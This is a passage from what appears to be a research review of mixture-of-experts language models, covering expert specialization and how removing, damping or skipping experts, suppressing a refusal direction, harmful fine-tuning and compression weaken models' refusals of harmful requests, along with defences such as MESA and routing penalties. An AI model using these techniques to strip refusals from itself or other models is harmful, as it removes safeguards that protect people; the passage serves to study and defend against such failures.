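Divergence during training affects which model a developer gets, but it can't make a released model's answers vary between identical requests, because the weights no longer change. If Xin's result holds at larger scale, a company that retrained a sparse model on a different number of processors could get the same loss but a different top token at many positions. In Xin's small models, the top token differed at 31% of positions. Keeping the layout fixed and using deterministic software would avoid this. A dense model would be easier to reproduce, though much less so at low precision.

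None of these experiments tested whether such models differ in their values or in which requests they refuse. Xin measured predictions on web text, and the studies of reinforcement learning mostly scored models on mathematics, logic and programming. Two models can word the same refusal differently, so models that predict different tokens may still behave the same way. Equal loss doesn't show that models behave alike either, because borderline harmful requests are rare in ordinary text and barely affect the average loss. Testing this would require retraining several sparse and dense instruction-following models, giving them all the same borderline requests, and comparing their refusals with those of models trained from a new seed.

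## Routing records and what experts specialize in

Routing records list the experts that ran for each token in each layer. Researchers use them to look for experts that specialize by subject, as the word "expert" suggests, with one for medicine and another for law. If a sparse model worked that way, a poorly trained medicine expert would cause mistakes in medicine and few elsewhere. In 2026, several groups drew conclusions from these records that seem to contradict each other.

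### Measuring a preference for a subject

Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*, measure an expert's preference for a domain, such as medical text, by the ratio

$$\frac{p(\text{domain} \mid \text{expert})}{p(\text{domain})}$$

The ratio is the share of the expert's tokens that come from the domain, divided by the domain's share of all tokens. Suppose a collection has 10,000 tokens, 1,000 of them medical, and each token uses one expert. If expert 5 processes 400 tokens and 120 of these are medical, the ratio is 0.30 / 0.10 = 3. A ratio of 1 would mean no preference, and the highest possible value here is 10. Despite this preference for medical tokens, 70% of expert 5's tokens come from other subjects, and other experts process 880 of the 1,000 medical tokens.

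High ratios can also arise by chance. If experts each received only 20 tokens, drawn at random, they would get two medical tokens on average, but about 13% of them would get four or more, giving a ratio of at least 2. In a layer of 64 such experts, eight or nine would appear to favor medicine by chance alone. *The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) therefore compares each expert with a simulated one that receives the same number of tokens at random.

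### From Mixtral to gpt-oss-20b

In 2024, the developers of Mixtral-8×7B counted how many of each expert's tokens came from each source in the Pile, a large text collection. According to Lasy and colleagues, the developers found little systematic variation across sources and concluded that routing follows syntax more closely than topic. Mixtral may have been a special case. In *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026) think its weak specialization is likely due to sparse upcycling, which builds the experts from copies of a dense model's feed-forward block.

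Lasy and colleagues repeated the analysis on gpt-oss-20b, which uses 4 of 32 experts, with about 10 million tokens from 16 parts of the Pile. The ratios clustered tightly around 1 in an early, a middle and a late layer. If each part had its own experts, most ratios would be near 0 and a few would be far above 1. The exceptions were some experts that the router chose much more often for one source, such as code from GitHub or scientific papers from ArXiv.

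A router's scores are dot products, which helps explain this. If expert i has the learned vector r_i, its scores for two tokens with vectors h₁ and h₂ satisfy

$$|r_i \cdot h_1 - r_i \cdot h_2| \le \lVert r_i \rVert \, \lVert h_1 - h_2 \rVert$$

Tokens with similar vectors therefore get similar scores. The subject of a text affects routing only by changing those vectors. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick prove a tighter version of this limit and confirm the pattern in five models. Two very different vectors can also get the same scores if they differ only in directions that don't affect the scores. In the first layer of gpt-oss-20b, the router sent the word "apple" to largely the same experts in everyday text and in program code. The overlap was smaller in later layers, where attention had added more context.

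Subjects seem to matter more for images than for text. Marsili, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Domain Specialists in Multimodal Mixture-of-Experts for Efficient Adaptation*, studied models that process both. Text vectors clustered by part of speech more than by subject, while image vectors clustered by subject more than by color or position in the image. In one layer of Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, they identified 23 medical experts from the router's weights alone, and medical images did use these experts most.

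### Experts that every subject uses

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Illusion of Specialization* that a small group of experts dominates routing in every subject. They ran three models on MMLU, grouped its 57 subjects into nine domains, and looked for experts that ranked among the top k in more than 80% of the domains. From these they kept the experts with the best combinations of high and stable rank, which left two to five per layer. The table shows one layer from each model.

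| Model | Layer | Experts in the group | Share of the router's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 19 | 4 of 64 | 70.5% |
| OLMoE | 8 | 2 of 64 | 29.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 33 | 5 of 128 | 67.0% |

These figures are the router's average probabilities at the last token of each question, where a model taking a multiple-choice test is about to choose a letter, whether the question concerns law or chemistry. They do not mean that four experts process 70% of all tokens, which load balancing would make unlikely.

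Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick observed a similar effect in gpt-oss-20b. In later layers, the model used nearly the same experts to read a difficult exam question and an encyclopedia passage about Wimbledon, but the routes diverged once it began to answer the question. When the researchers kept only the 12 busiest of the 32 experts in the last two layers, loss rose by less than 10% on prompts but substantially on generated answers. They suggest that, while reading the prompt, these layers were already preparing the standard opening of the model's reasoning. A routing record of prompts alone can therefore omit most of what experts do in an answer.

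To test whether the shared experts matter, Wang, Xu and colleagues removed them from one layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite at a time. The share of correct answers on MMLU fell from 39% to 12% for layer 2, 9% for layer 10 and 3% for layer 26. The share of questions left unanswered rose from 3% to between 36% and 38%. After the removal in layer 26, only about 5% of the model's answers were correct, compared with the 25% expected from guessing among four options. This looks more like damage to the model's ability to answer in the expected form than a loss of knowledge. The researchers acknowledge that they did not remove other experts for comparison, so the test can't show how unusual the shared experts are.

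Wang, Xu and colleagues distinguish these groups from "super experts", a term from a 2025 paper by Su and colleagues for a few individual experts that are disproportionately active and critical to a model. Su and colleagues judged experts individually, whereas Wang, Xu and colleagues looked for groups that stay together across subjects. If a model depends on such experts for everything, removing them should harm its performance on every subject.

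### Boosting and damping experts

A preference in a routing record is a correlation. It doesn't show that an expert improves the model's answers in that subject, which researchers can test by changing the expert's weight. Do, Le and Tran (2026), in *Do Domain-specific Experts exist in MoE-based LLMs?*, first gave each expert e a score for a domain D:

$$g(e) = p(e \mid D)\,\bigl[\,p(S \mid e) - p(C \mid e)\,\bigr]$$

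Here p(e | D) is the fraction of the domain's tokens that the expert runs on. S is the set of tokens that most affect the model's loss, and C is the set of remaining tokens. An expert that runs on 20% of the domain's tokens, with 70% of those in S and 30% in C, gets 0.2 × (0.7 − 0.3) = 0.08.

Do and colleagues then tripled the router's weight for the highest-scoring expert. All ten models tested scored higher, by 3% to 45%, on a 10% sample of the mathematics questions in MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. In a larger test on four models and four subjects, they boosted about 1% of the experts, and average accuracy rose by 1.5 to 14.5 points.

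Boosting an expert evidently can improve a model's score, but three details make it doubtful that these are subject experts:

- The score uses text from only one domain, so an expert that is just as busy in every other subject can rank first. A member of Wang, Xu and colleagues' shared group could qualify.
- The largest gain was in chemistry, where gpt-oss-120b improved from 50.2% to 79.2%. Fine-tuning raised the same score to 79.8%, and a method that boosts experts linked to reasoning raised it to 78.0%. Since three different methods had nearly the same effect, the original model's problem was probably not a neglected chemistry expert.
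- In gpt-oss-20b, boosting the 20 top biology experts fivefold raised accuracy from 76.4% to 78.7%, but cutting their weights to a tenth also raised it slightly, to 77.0%. Boosting only the top five or ten lowered it to about 73%.

Do and colleagues compared boosting selected experts with the unmodified model, fine-tuning and the reasoning method. A further comparison, boosting randomly chosen experts by the same amount, would show how much of the gain depends on which experts are chosen.

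In *What Gets Activated*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) distinguish an expert's preference for a domain from its influence on the model's output. Their "domain experts" are those the router selects often and confidently on text from one domain. Their "driver experts" are those whose routing scores change the output most when disturbed. The table shows results on a test of recognizing emotions in dialogue after they reduced the routing scores of each kind. The values are accuracy in percent, except for Qwen1.5-MoE, where they are weighted F1 scores, which account for both missed cases and false alarms.

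| Model | Original | Domain experts reduced | Driver experts reduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8×7B | 51.4 | 43.1 | 44.1 |
| DeepSeek-MoE | 60.8 | 55.6 | 51.5 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 61.3 | 54.2 | 50.3 |

Hu and colleagues conclude that reducing driver experts does more harm than reducing domain experts. This held in two models, but in Mixtral the domain experts mattered slightly more. The experts that a domain uses most are not reliably the ones its answers depend on most.

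### Narrow functions or many small topics

Herbst and colleagues argue that experts specialize in tasks much narrower than a subject. For hundreds of experts in three models, they collected the 20 passages in which each expert's weighted output was largest and had a language model describe the expert's role in one sentence. One expert in a late layer of OLMoE closes brackets in LaTeX, a typesetting language for mathematics. Another, in an early layer, completes chemical terms such as "glutamine", and one in Qwen3-30B-A3B responds to the names of Iranian provinces and counties.

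A second language model then used each description to judge ten passages on which the expert had been active and ten on which other experts had been. Most descriptions got an F1 score above 0.8, where 1 is perfect.

Herbst and colleagues also tested 30 OLMoE experts on new sentences written to match each expert's description. In most cases, the expert was among the eight in its layer that contributed most to the predicted word. On sentences written for other experts, it did not run in 80% of cases. OLMoE uses 8 of 64 experts for each token, so an average expert is idle for 87.5% of tokens anyway, which makes the 80% figure less informative. The method also estimates each expert's contribution without removing the expert, so it can't show whether other experts would compensate if that expert were removed.

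Lasy and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion about how coherent an expert is. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a token's vector into a small number of active features, ideally with one meaning each. For each expert they took the 20 features that best predicted its selection and sorted them into about 50 groups by meaning. If an expert had a single subject, all 20 would fall into one group. Random features would fall into about

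$$50 \times \left(1 - \left(\tfrac{49}{50}\right)^{20}\right) \approx 16.6$$

groups. The observed averages were 11.3 in a late layer of gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in the last layer of OLMoE, so experts are more coherent than chance but far from having one subject. One expert responded to both C/C++ preprocessor directives and spices and herbs.

Lasy and colleagues suggest two reasons why an expert may combine unrelated topics. Such topics rarely occur together, so they interfere little when they share an expert. Load balancing may also contribute if developers apply it to small batches. When a batch covers only a few subjects, balancing spreads them over all the experts, which works against giving each subject its own expert.

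### Specialized neurons in mixed experts

An expert used for many subjects may still contain parts that serve only one. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) measured how much each neuron, an individual entry of an expert's intermediate vector, contributed to the layer's output on chat, mathematics, medicine, Chinese text and code, and selected the top 6.25% of neurons for each kind of text.

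In six models, two samples from the same domain shared 58–74% of these neurons, while samples from different domains shared 15–24%. Random selection would give about 6%. The overlap within a domain was also well above what shared experts alone would produce, so particular neurons inside those experts recur across samples.

Zhou and colleagues then applied a ratio similar to the one at the start to neurons that ranked highly for only one domain. They called an expert enriched for a domain if it held a significantly larger share of that domain's neurons than expected. On average, 13–23% of experts were enriched for a given domain, and these held 66–83% of the neurons exclusive to it. On new text, the enriched experts' share of routing assignments was 26 percentage points higher for their own domain than for others in Qwen3-30B-A3B, but less than 4 points higher in Qwen1.5-MoE. Groups of experts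 are therefore used more for some domains than for others, but the size of the difference varies widely between models, and the same experts also do other work.

### Which disagreements are about definitions

Much of the conflict arises because the studies counted different things. Expert 5 in the first example could satisfy nearly all the definitions. It favors medical text by a factor of 3, might produce its largest outputs on chemical suffixes, and could still receive most of its tokens from unrelated topics. Herbst and colleagues would describe the suffixes, because they select passages by output size. Lasy and colleagues would include the other topics, because they consider every token the expert receives.

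The two groups' scores differ partly because F1 depends on the share of test passages in which the expert is active. Lasy and colleagues tested Herbst and colleagues' method on 15 passages with the expert active and 85 without, and it scored 0.31 on OLMoE and 0.38 on gpt-oss-20b. A judge that always answers "active" gets an F1 score of 0.26 on that mix, but 0.67 when half the passages are active. Lasy and colleagues' own descriptions scored higher, at 0.60 and 0.49, but still leave much of the routing unexplained.

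Two studies of Qwen3-30B-A3B seem to conflict more directly. Wang, Xu and colleagues found that the top experts of two domains had an average Jaccard similarity of 0.87, while Zhou and colleagues found large differences between domains. The choice of text probably explains most of the conflict. The first study's main results come from the last token of English multiple-choice questions, and the second study used all the tokens of much more varied material. Zhou and colleagues also found that, within the same subject or language, multiple-choice and free-text tasks shared only 35% of their top neurons, while two samples in the same format shared more than 60%. Testing in a single format will therefore make different subjects look more alike.

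Sparse models can route text on the same subject to different experts. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick fed three sparse models solutions that 60 language models had written to 30 competition mathematics problems. Solutions to the same problem by different language models shared about 60% of their most-used experts, no more than solutions to different problems by the same language model. The style of the solution affected routing about as much as the problem did.

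Neither better definitions nor routing records can settle whether damaging the experts that favor a subject harms that subject more than others. A convincing test would damage those experts and, for comparison, equally busy ones chosen at random, then compare the losses in several subjects. Other researchers have switched refusals of harmful requests on and off by removing a few experts, but as Lasy and colleagues point out, this shows only that an expert takes part in a behavior, not that it does nothing else.

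### Where a sparse model is likely to fail

A failure of expert 5 would affect 12% of medical tokens but only 3% of other tokens (280 of 9,000). Mistakes would be more frequent in medicine, but 70% of the affected tokens would be in other subjects. Most experts in gpt-oss-20b have ratios close to 1, so a fault in one of them should not affect any one subject much more than the others.

If Herbst and colleagues are right, a faulty expert should instead cause one narrow kind of mistake wherever its function is needed, such as unclosed brackets in both physics and mathematics papers. Damage to experts that every subject uses should produce malformed or missing answers, as it did in DeepSeek-V2-Lite. Rare kinds of text may be vulnerable too, since OLMoE's least-used experts were disproportionately important in He and colleagues' tests.

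Pruning, which permanently removes parts of a model to save memory, offers some evidence about which abilities fail first. Zhou and colleagues compared their method, which removes neurons, with REAP, which removes whole experts. With a quarter of GLM-4.7-Flash's neurons or experts removed, REAP scored lower than neuron pruning on tests of knowledge (61.6 against 69.4 on MMLU, and 55.4 against 68.1 on a Chinese equivalent), but the two methods were within 1.2 points of each other on programming. The methods used different sample texts to decide what to keep, which may account for part of the gap on knowledge tests.

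The choice of sample texts can drastically change how well a compressed model performs. When Zhou and colleagues used samples from eleven domains to remove half of Qwen3-30B-A3B's expert neurons, its score on the MBPP programming problems fell to 4.0. When they removed the same number using only the five domains in which the model writes free text, it scored 66.8. A compressed sparse model may therefore fail at whatever its developers left out of the samples. This is not clearly an effect of routing, since dense models also have neurons and could fail in the same way.

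The evidence for intact models is thinner, because none of these studies sorted a model's ordinary mistakes by the experts that had run. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick found that routers gave their first-choice expert a lower probability when the researchers shuffled or reversed the words of 16 web texts. They did not measure routing margins or the model's errors on these texts. If lower probabilities for the first choice also mean smaller margins, rounding would more often change which experts run on unfamiliar text, and a sparse model's answers would be least repeatable there.

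## Interventions on experts that affect refusal and safety

Routing records show which experts run on a text, but not which ones the model's behavior depends on. Researchers have tested which experts refusal depends on by removing experts and counting how many harmful requests the model still refuses. If refusal depends on a few experts, an ordinary change that happens to affect them could make the model unsafe without lowering its scores on capability tests.

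### What an ablation test has to compare

Suppose a model refuses 90 of 100 harmful requests, but only 70 after researchers remove 12 experts. The drop could mean that those experts support refusal, that removing any 12 experts would have a similar effect, or that the model now writes nonsense, which does not count as a refusal.

Researchers can separate these explanations by also removing 12 random experts, several times over, and testing general ability each time. If the model refuses 88 requests without a random dozen, the choice of experts accounts for 18 of the 20 points:

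$$R_{\text{random}} - R_{\text{selected}} = 88 - 70 = 18$$

The random experts used for comparison should receive about as many tokens as the selected ones, since removing an expert that receives no tokens changes nothing. The model should also stay accurate on ordinary tasks. If it often fails to answer at all, as DeepSeek-V2-Lite did in Wang, Xu and colleagues' removal test, a fall in refusals is weak evidence about safety.

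The test also needs a repeat run of the unmodified model, because rounding can change a refusal. In *SafeStart*, Potraghloo, Shokoufa and colleagues (2026) gave seven sparse models 472 harmful requests, each with added text that discouraged refusal. They used greedy decoding, then reran the same requests in a different order. Depending on the model, between 8 and 36 answers (1.7–7.6%) changed from safe to harmful or back. The changes largely canceled out, and the overall rate never moved by more than 2.75 points in any of their reruns. So whether a sparse model refuses a borderline request can depend on what else is in the batch. They didn't test dense models, which may vary just as much.

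### Removing a handful of experts

*SAFEx* (2025) reports ablation tests on Qwen3-30B-A3B, Qwen1.5-MoE, DeepSeek-MoE-16B and Mixtral-8×7B. Removing 2 to 12 experts lowered the refusal rate by 20 to 22 percentage points in each model. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, removing 12 of the 6,144 experts lowered the refusal rate from 93.6% to 71.6%.

Those 12 experts are 0.2% of the total, but they can make up as much as 3% of the experts used for a single token. Each token uses 8 experts in each of 48 layers, or 384 in all. Even 3% is a small share for such a large effect, although the model continued to refuse most harmful requests without them.

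*SAFEx* concludes that safety depends disproportionately on a few specialized experts. The evidence is incomplete because the ablation tests include neither random experts nor a check of general ability. A comparison on Qwen3-30B-A3B partly makes up for the missing random control, since removing 15 experts chosen by a simpler method caused a drop of only 7 points. The effect therefore depends on which experts are removed, but one alternative set isn't enough to tell what removing a typical random set would do.

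*MESA* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared the effects of disabling safety-related and random experts in DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Qwen3-30B-A3B. Disabling the safety-related experts reduced safety more in most settings. But on a harder set of requests, disabling random experts also made Qwen3-30B-A3B substantially less safe. Random experts are probably selected less often than safety-related ones on such requests, which could account for part of the difference in effect.

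Some researchers also try to defeat refusals. According to Potraghloo and colleagues' summary of this work, models largely keep their accuracy without the components involved.

### How much of the refusal signal comes from experts

Refusal has a simple internal structure in dense models too. *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models* (Marbut, Wheeler and Olson, 2026) builds on a 2024 finding by Arditi and colleagues that a single direction in a dense model's token vectors controls refusal. A direction is like an axis on a graph, and each vector's position along it is one number. Suppressing this direction made the dense models in that study comply with more than 75% of harmful requests.

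Marbut and colleagues repeated the experiment on gpt-oss-20b, Mixtral-8×7B and OLMoE, each with three different system prompts (the standing instructions that precede a user's request). When they suppressed the signal in a whole layer, the models answered 66–94% of 100 harmful requests. That signal includes contributions from attention and from earlier layers, so they then tested how much of the effect they could reproduce with a signal taken only from experts.

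| Source of the signal | Average share of the whole-layer result |
|---|---|
| One expert, location chosen freely | 78% |
| All experts in a layer, location chosen freely | 78% |
| One expert, same location as the whole-layer test | 54% |
| All experts, same location as the whole-layer test | 61% |

A single expert can carry a strong refusal signal, but the layer where refusal is easiest to suppress is often not the layer with the most influential expert. Marbut and colleagues conclude that refusal is spread unevenly across the model and is partly outside the experts.

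The shares in the table somewhat overstate the role of experts, because they include harmful requests that the models answered even without any intervention. OLMoE answered 64% of the harmful requests with no intervention and no system prompt. Subtracting these answers lowers the first average from 78% to about 73% and the third from 54% to about 45%. The averages also hide large differences. At the fixed location, a single expert had almost the full effect in OLMoE and no measurable effect in Mixtral.

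Experts mattered less when the system prompt contained safety instructions. Averaged over the two fixed-location tests, the share fell from 76% with no system prompt to 54% with a brief instruction to refuse and 43% with longer safety guidelines. Marbut and colleagues suggest that attention applies the prompt's instructions while the experts store refusal behavior learned in training, but they did not isolate attention to test this.

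### Why the two results can both be true

*SAFEx* measures how many refusals disappear when particular experts are disabled. Marbut and colleagues leave every expert in place and measure how much a signal taken from an expert's output can suppress refusal. An expert can be necessary for some refusals even if it supplies little of this signal.

Suppose a model refuses when its total refusal signal exceeds 10. For one request, attention supplies 7 and four experts supply 1.5, 1, 1 and 0.5, for a total of 11. Removing the first expert lowers the total to 9.5, so the model complies, although that expert supplied only 14% of the signal. For a more blatant request, attention might supply 12 while the experts supply the same amounts, for a total of 16. Removing the first expert then leaves 14.5, and the model still refuses. This would explain why Qwen3-30B-A3B kept most of its refusals after losing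 12 experts.

The two papers disagree more directly about how useful routing records are for choosing experts. *SAFEx* uses them to identify experts whose removal weakens refusal. Marbut and colleagues found that experts chosen from routing records gave a more effective signal than random ones only in gpt-oss-20b. Mixtral is the only model in both the *SAFEx* removal tests and Marbut and colleagues' experiments. Removing two of its experts lowered refusal by 20 points in *SAFEx*, but Marbut and colleagues found that experts chosen from routing records did no better than random ones in Mixtral. The selection rules differ, and Marbut and colleagues suggest that theirs may favor experts that recognize harmful content over those that produce refusals. *SAFEx* did not test the removal of random experts, so it isn't possible to say how much of its Mixtral result depends on which experts were removed.

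Neither study shows that refusal is more concentrated in sparse models than in dense ones. A dense model's refusals depend heavily on one direction in its activations, and many parts of the network can contribute to it. *SAFEx* tested two Qwen3 models with jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get around refusals. The refusal rate fell by 48.4 points in the sparse model and by 27.8 in the dense Qwen3-32B. The gap could come from training or from size, since the dense model uses about ten times as many parameters per token. Nobody removed an equivalent set of neurons from the dense model for comparison.

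### Running fewer experts to save time

Potraghloo and colleagues studied how operators can accidentally weaken refusal when they speed up a sparse model by running fewer experts per token than it used in training. Operators usually check only accuracy after making this change. The researchers kept about two thirds of the experts, a setting that earlier work recommended based on accuracy. The table shows how many harmful requests seven models answered when the prompt discouraged refusal.

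| Model | Experts per token | Answered, all experts | Answered, fewer experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 4 → 3 | 46.6% | 65.0% |
| OLMoE | 8 → 6 | 24.2% | 33.7% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 6 → 4 | 43.6% | 50.2% |
| Ling-lite-1.5 | 6 → 4 | 41.7% | 42.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 4 → 3 | 6.6% | 6.0% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 8 → 6 | 10.0% | 5.8% |
| Moonlight-16B | 6 → 4 | 86.9% | 81.6% |

Only the first three increases are statistically significant. Two other models became significantly less safe only when the researchers removed more experts. Accuracy on MMLU fell by at most 1.8 points, so an operator who checked only MMLU would have missed the change in safety. Qwen1.5-MoE answered 7.6% of requests with no added text in both cases.

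A language model judged these answers, and people who checked a sample confirmed the largest effect but not the smallest. Counting only clearly harmful answers, they found an increase of 13.6 points for Qwen1.5-MoE and one of 2.5 points for DeepSeek-V2-Lite, though the smaller increase could be due to chance. On 889 new requests, the language model's judgments again showed increases for all three models, of 21.4, 10.3 and 5.8 points in the order of the table.

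These speedups drop the lowest-ranked experts for each token, whatever their connection to refusal. This can make a model less safe, partly because of how it weights its experts. In the formula at the start, the weights of the chosen experts are rescaled to add up to one, but some models skip this step. In those models, if four experts have weights of 0.30, 0.20, 0.15 and 0.10, dropping the last lowers the total from 0.75 to 0.65, so the experts contribute less to the token's vector. All five models that skip the rescaling became significantly less safe at some reduced number of experts. Of the four that rescale, only Qwen3-30B-A3B did, and only when it used two experts per token instead of eight, which also made its accuracy collapse.

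Removing experts also lowers the total expert weight, so Potraghloo and colleagues tested the two changes separately. Keeping every expert but lowering the weights to the same total increased harmful answers in all three affected models. Removing experts while restoring the total weight increased them only in Qwen1.5-MoE. In the other two models, the weaker contribution of the experts as a group therefore seems to matter more than the absence of particular experts. This is consistent with a refusal signal that many components contribute to.

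In Qwen1.5-MoE, 92 of the 101 answers that went from safe to harmful already differed from the original model's answers at the first token. Potraghloo and colleagues therefore run all experts on the prompt and the first eight tokens of the answer, and fewer after that. With this method, the rate of harmful answers fell by 0.6 points from the original model's in Qwen1.5-MoE, and rose by 1.3 points in OLMoE and 0.6 in DeepSeek-V2-Lite. The method kept at least 85% of the speedup in batches of 8 and 32 requests. It protects less well when the model begins to refuse or comply later in its answer.

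The result also matters for the batch-aware routing that Oncescu and colleagues proposed, which gives a request fewer experts when the server is quiet. They measured only accuracy. A model served this way might refuse a borderline request when the server is busy but answer it when the server is quiet. The effect should be limited because the normal router still processes the prompt.

### Fine-tuning and compression

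Further training can also weaken refusal. In *Defending MoE LLMs against Harmful Fine-Tuning via Safety Routing Alignment*, Kim, Song and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned sparse models to summarize dialogues, using 5,000 ordinary examples and 500 harmful ones. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that the models answered unsafely, including results with a protective method.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After | After, with protection |
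|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | 0 | 62 | 5 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 3 | 49 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 0 | 70 | 1 |

Because the training data included harmful examples, this was more than an ordinary accident, though a company that lets customers fine-tune its models could receive such data. Fine-tuning on 5,500 harmless instructions also made the models less safe, but to a lesser degree.

As harmful answers increased, so did the difference between the routes that harmful requests took before and after fine-tuning. The protective method adds a penalty for this difference. For a harmful request x, it compares the router's probabilities p in the original and fine-tuned models:

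$$\text{penalty} = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(p_{\text{original}}(x)\,\|\,p_{\text{fine-tuned}}(x)\bigr)$$

The penalty is zero if the probabilities match. It added about 2% to OLMoE's training time and lowered the summarization scores of the three models in the table by at most one point.

Kim and colleagues attribute the loss of safety after fine-tuning to harmful requests no longer reaching the right experts. Their main experiments changed only attention weights, so the experts themselves did not change. But a router computes its scores from a token's vector, so a penalty that keeps the scores the same also limits how far the vector can change. The penalty might therefore preserve refusal by preserving the experts' inputs, regardless of which experts run. Forcing a model fine-tuned without the penalty to use its original routes would help separate the two explanations. Kim and colleagues also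 note that dense models, which have no router, lose refusals through fine-tuning too.

The evidence on compression is mixed. *Unmasking the Hidden Fairness, Bias, and Safety Costs of Compression* reports tests on two sparse models, Qwen3-30B-A3B and ERNIE-4.5-21B. Removing or merging experts changed safety and fairness, and the changes depended heavily on the proportion of safety data. One merging method caused the most instability. Quantization, which can also change which experts tokens are routed to, was generally more stable but still had some effect.

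Compression does not always make a model less safe. Potraghloo and colleagues found that the official 4-bit version of Qwen1.5-MoE answered harmful requests less often than the original, by 8.5 percentage points, although it lost more accuracy than the version with fewer experts. For language models in general, *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) reports that naive quantization can weaken safety, and proposes storing the most safety-relevant weights at higher precision.

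### Training that repairs experts or spreads refusal

If refusal depends too much on a few experts, developers could train more experts to support it. Sun and colleagues' method, MESA, selects experts that it can retrain with little harm to other abilities, and trains the router to send harmful requests to them. It keeps the routing of ordinary requests close to the original. The table compares MESA with ordinary fine-tuning and with GRPO, the reinforcement learning method described earlier. Safety is the percentage of safe answers on WildJailbreak, a set of difficult harmful requests.

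| Training | DeepSeek-V2-Lite, safety | DeepSeek-V2-Lite, GSM8K | Qwen3-30B-A3B, safety | Qwen3-30B-A3B, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.4 | 56.0 | 75.3 | 96.7 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 77.7 | 16.2 | 95.0 | 65.6 |
| GRPO | 44.1 | 59.1 | 94.4 | 96.4 |
| MESA | 90.9 | 66.1 | 97.7 | 96.4 |

MESA has a clear advantage on DeepSeek-V2-Lite. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, GRPO came within about three points of MESA on safety without treating experts specially, and it scored higher on programming (76.0 against 69.4 on an extended version of MBPP) and graduate-level science (52.0 against 49.5). Models trained with MESA stayed safer than the originals in most tests where experts were disabled, which is more direct evidence that the method spreads refusal across experts. Retraining only the router raised DeepSeek-V2-Lite's safety score to only 60.2, so most of the gain required changing the experts.

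Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models*, warn that safety training can steer harmful requests away from faulty experts without repairing them. When they restored a model's original routes after ordinary safety training, its safety gains collapsed. Their method keeps the routes fixed while retraining the faulty experts, then adjusts the router. They report near-perfect resistance to single-message jailbreaks in OLMoE, Qwen3-30B-A3B and Mixtral. They use "safety-critical" for the experts they repair, which are unusually active when a model wrongly complies. *SAFEx* uses the term for experts that help the model recognize or refuse harmful requests, so a finding about one group may not apply to the other.

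Retraining can also focus on the experts that already support refusal. The conference version of *SAFEx* reports that light retraining aimed at these experts improved refusal of jailbreaks. In Sun and colleagues' comparison, a method based on that work raised DeepSeek-V2-Lite's GSM8K score to 63.5 and its safety score to 64.0, well below the safety score of 90.9 with MESA.

*SEAL* (2026) instead aligns the shared expert, which the router can't bypass. This method won't work on Qwen3-30B-A3B, OLMoE or gpt-oss-20b, which have no shared experts.

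## Dense and sparse models trained under matched conditions

The dense and sparse Qwen3 models in *SAFEx* differed in more than routing. Researchers can remove some of the other differences by training both kinds of model from scratch on the same text, but they still have to decide what size of dense model to compare with a given sparse one.

### What to hold equal

*What Broke & Why* (2026) uses the example of a sparse model with 30 billion total and 3 billion active parameters. A dense model can match the sparse model's computation per token or its memory use, but not both.

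| Dense model for comparison | What is equal | What differs |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | Computation per token | The sparse model stores ten times as many weights |
| 30 billion parameters | Stored weights | The dense model does about ten times as much computation per token |

The two comparisons can give opposite results. If the small dense model solves 40% of a set of problems, the sparse model 50% and the large dense model 60%, whether the sparse model counts as better or worse depends on which dense model the researcher compares it with.

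Training data also complicates the choice. If all three models see the same tokens, the large dense model gets about ten times as much training computation as the sparse one. To match that computation, the sparse model would have to train on about ten times as many tokens, so its developers would need to find more text or repeat what they have.

Some theoretical work supports measuring model size by active parameters. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) derives the same rates of improvement with size for mixture-of-experts models as for dense ones, provided that only active parameters are counted. Routing adds an overhead proportional to k log(eM/k), where M is the number of experts and k is the number active per token. For k = 8, going from 128 to 256 experts raises this term by only 18%. But a single measure of size may not suit every task.

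### A path problem that more experts cannot solve

Jelassi, Mohri and colleagues (2024), in *Mixture of Parrots*, studied which abilities improve when a model gets more experts but keeps the same number of active parameters. They began with a problem about graphs, which are made up of points, called vertices, and edges that join pairs of them. Given a list of edges, a start s and a destination d, the model must decide whether a path of exactly two edges leads from s to d. This amounts to checking whether the list of vertices joined to s and the list joined to d have a vertex in common. If edges join s to vertices 2, 5 and 7, and d to vertices 3 and 5, the answer is yes, because both lists include vertex 5.

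In a one-layer transformer, attention collects what it can about all the edges into one vector at the last token. The router and the experts see only this vector. Jelassi and colleagues prove that a model can solve the problem only if

$$mH = \Omega\left(\frac{|V|}{\log N}\right)$$

Here m is the width of the vectors, H the number of attention heads, |V| the number of vertices and N the length of the input. The symbol Ω means that the left side must grow at least in proportion to the right. Roughly, each of the mH numbers that attention passes on holds log N bits, and together they must hold enough bits to describe which vertices s or d connects to. If attention loses that information, no number of experts can restore it.

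The bound applies equally to a dense feed-forward block, which also comes after attention. Sparse models do worse in the paper's comparison because of how they spend their parameters. A dense model of width |V| can solve the problem by giving each vertex its own place in the vector and averaging over the input. A place then gets twice the usual value if both s and d connect to that vertex. A sparse model with K experts and the same total parameters has to be narrower:

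$$m_{\text{sparse}} = \frac{m_{\text{dense}}}{\sqrt{K}}$$

With 64 experts, the sparse model is an eighth as wide as the dense one. Once the number of experts, K, exceeds roughly (log N)², the sparse model is too narrow to solve the problem. Keeping the vectors wide and making each expert smaller would avoid this particular limit.

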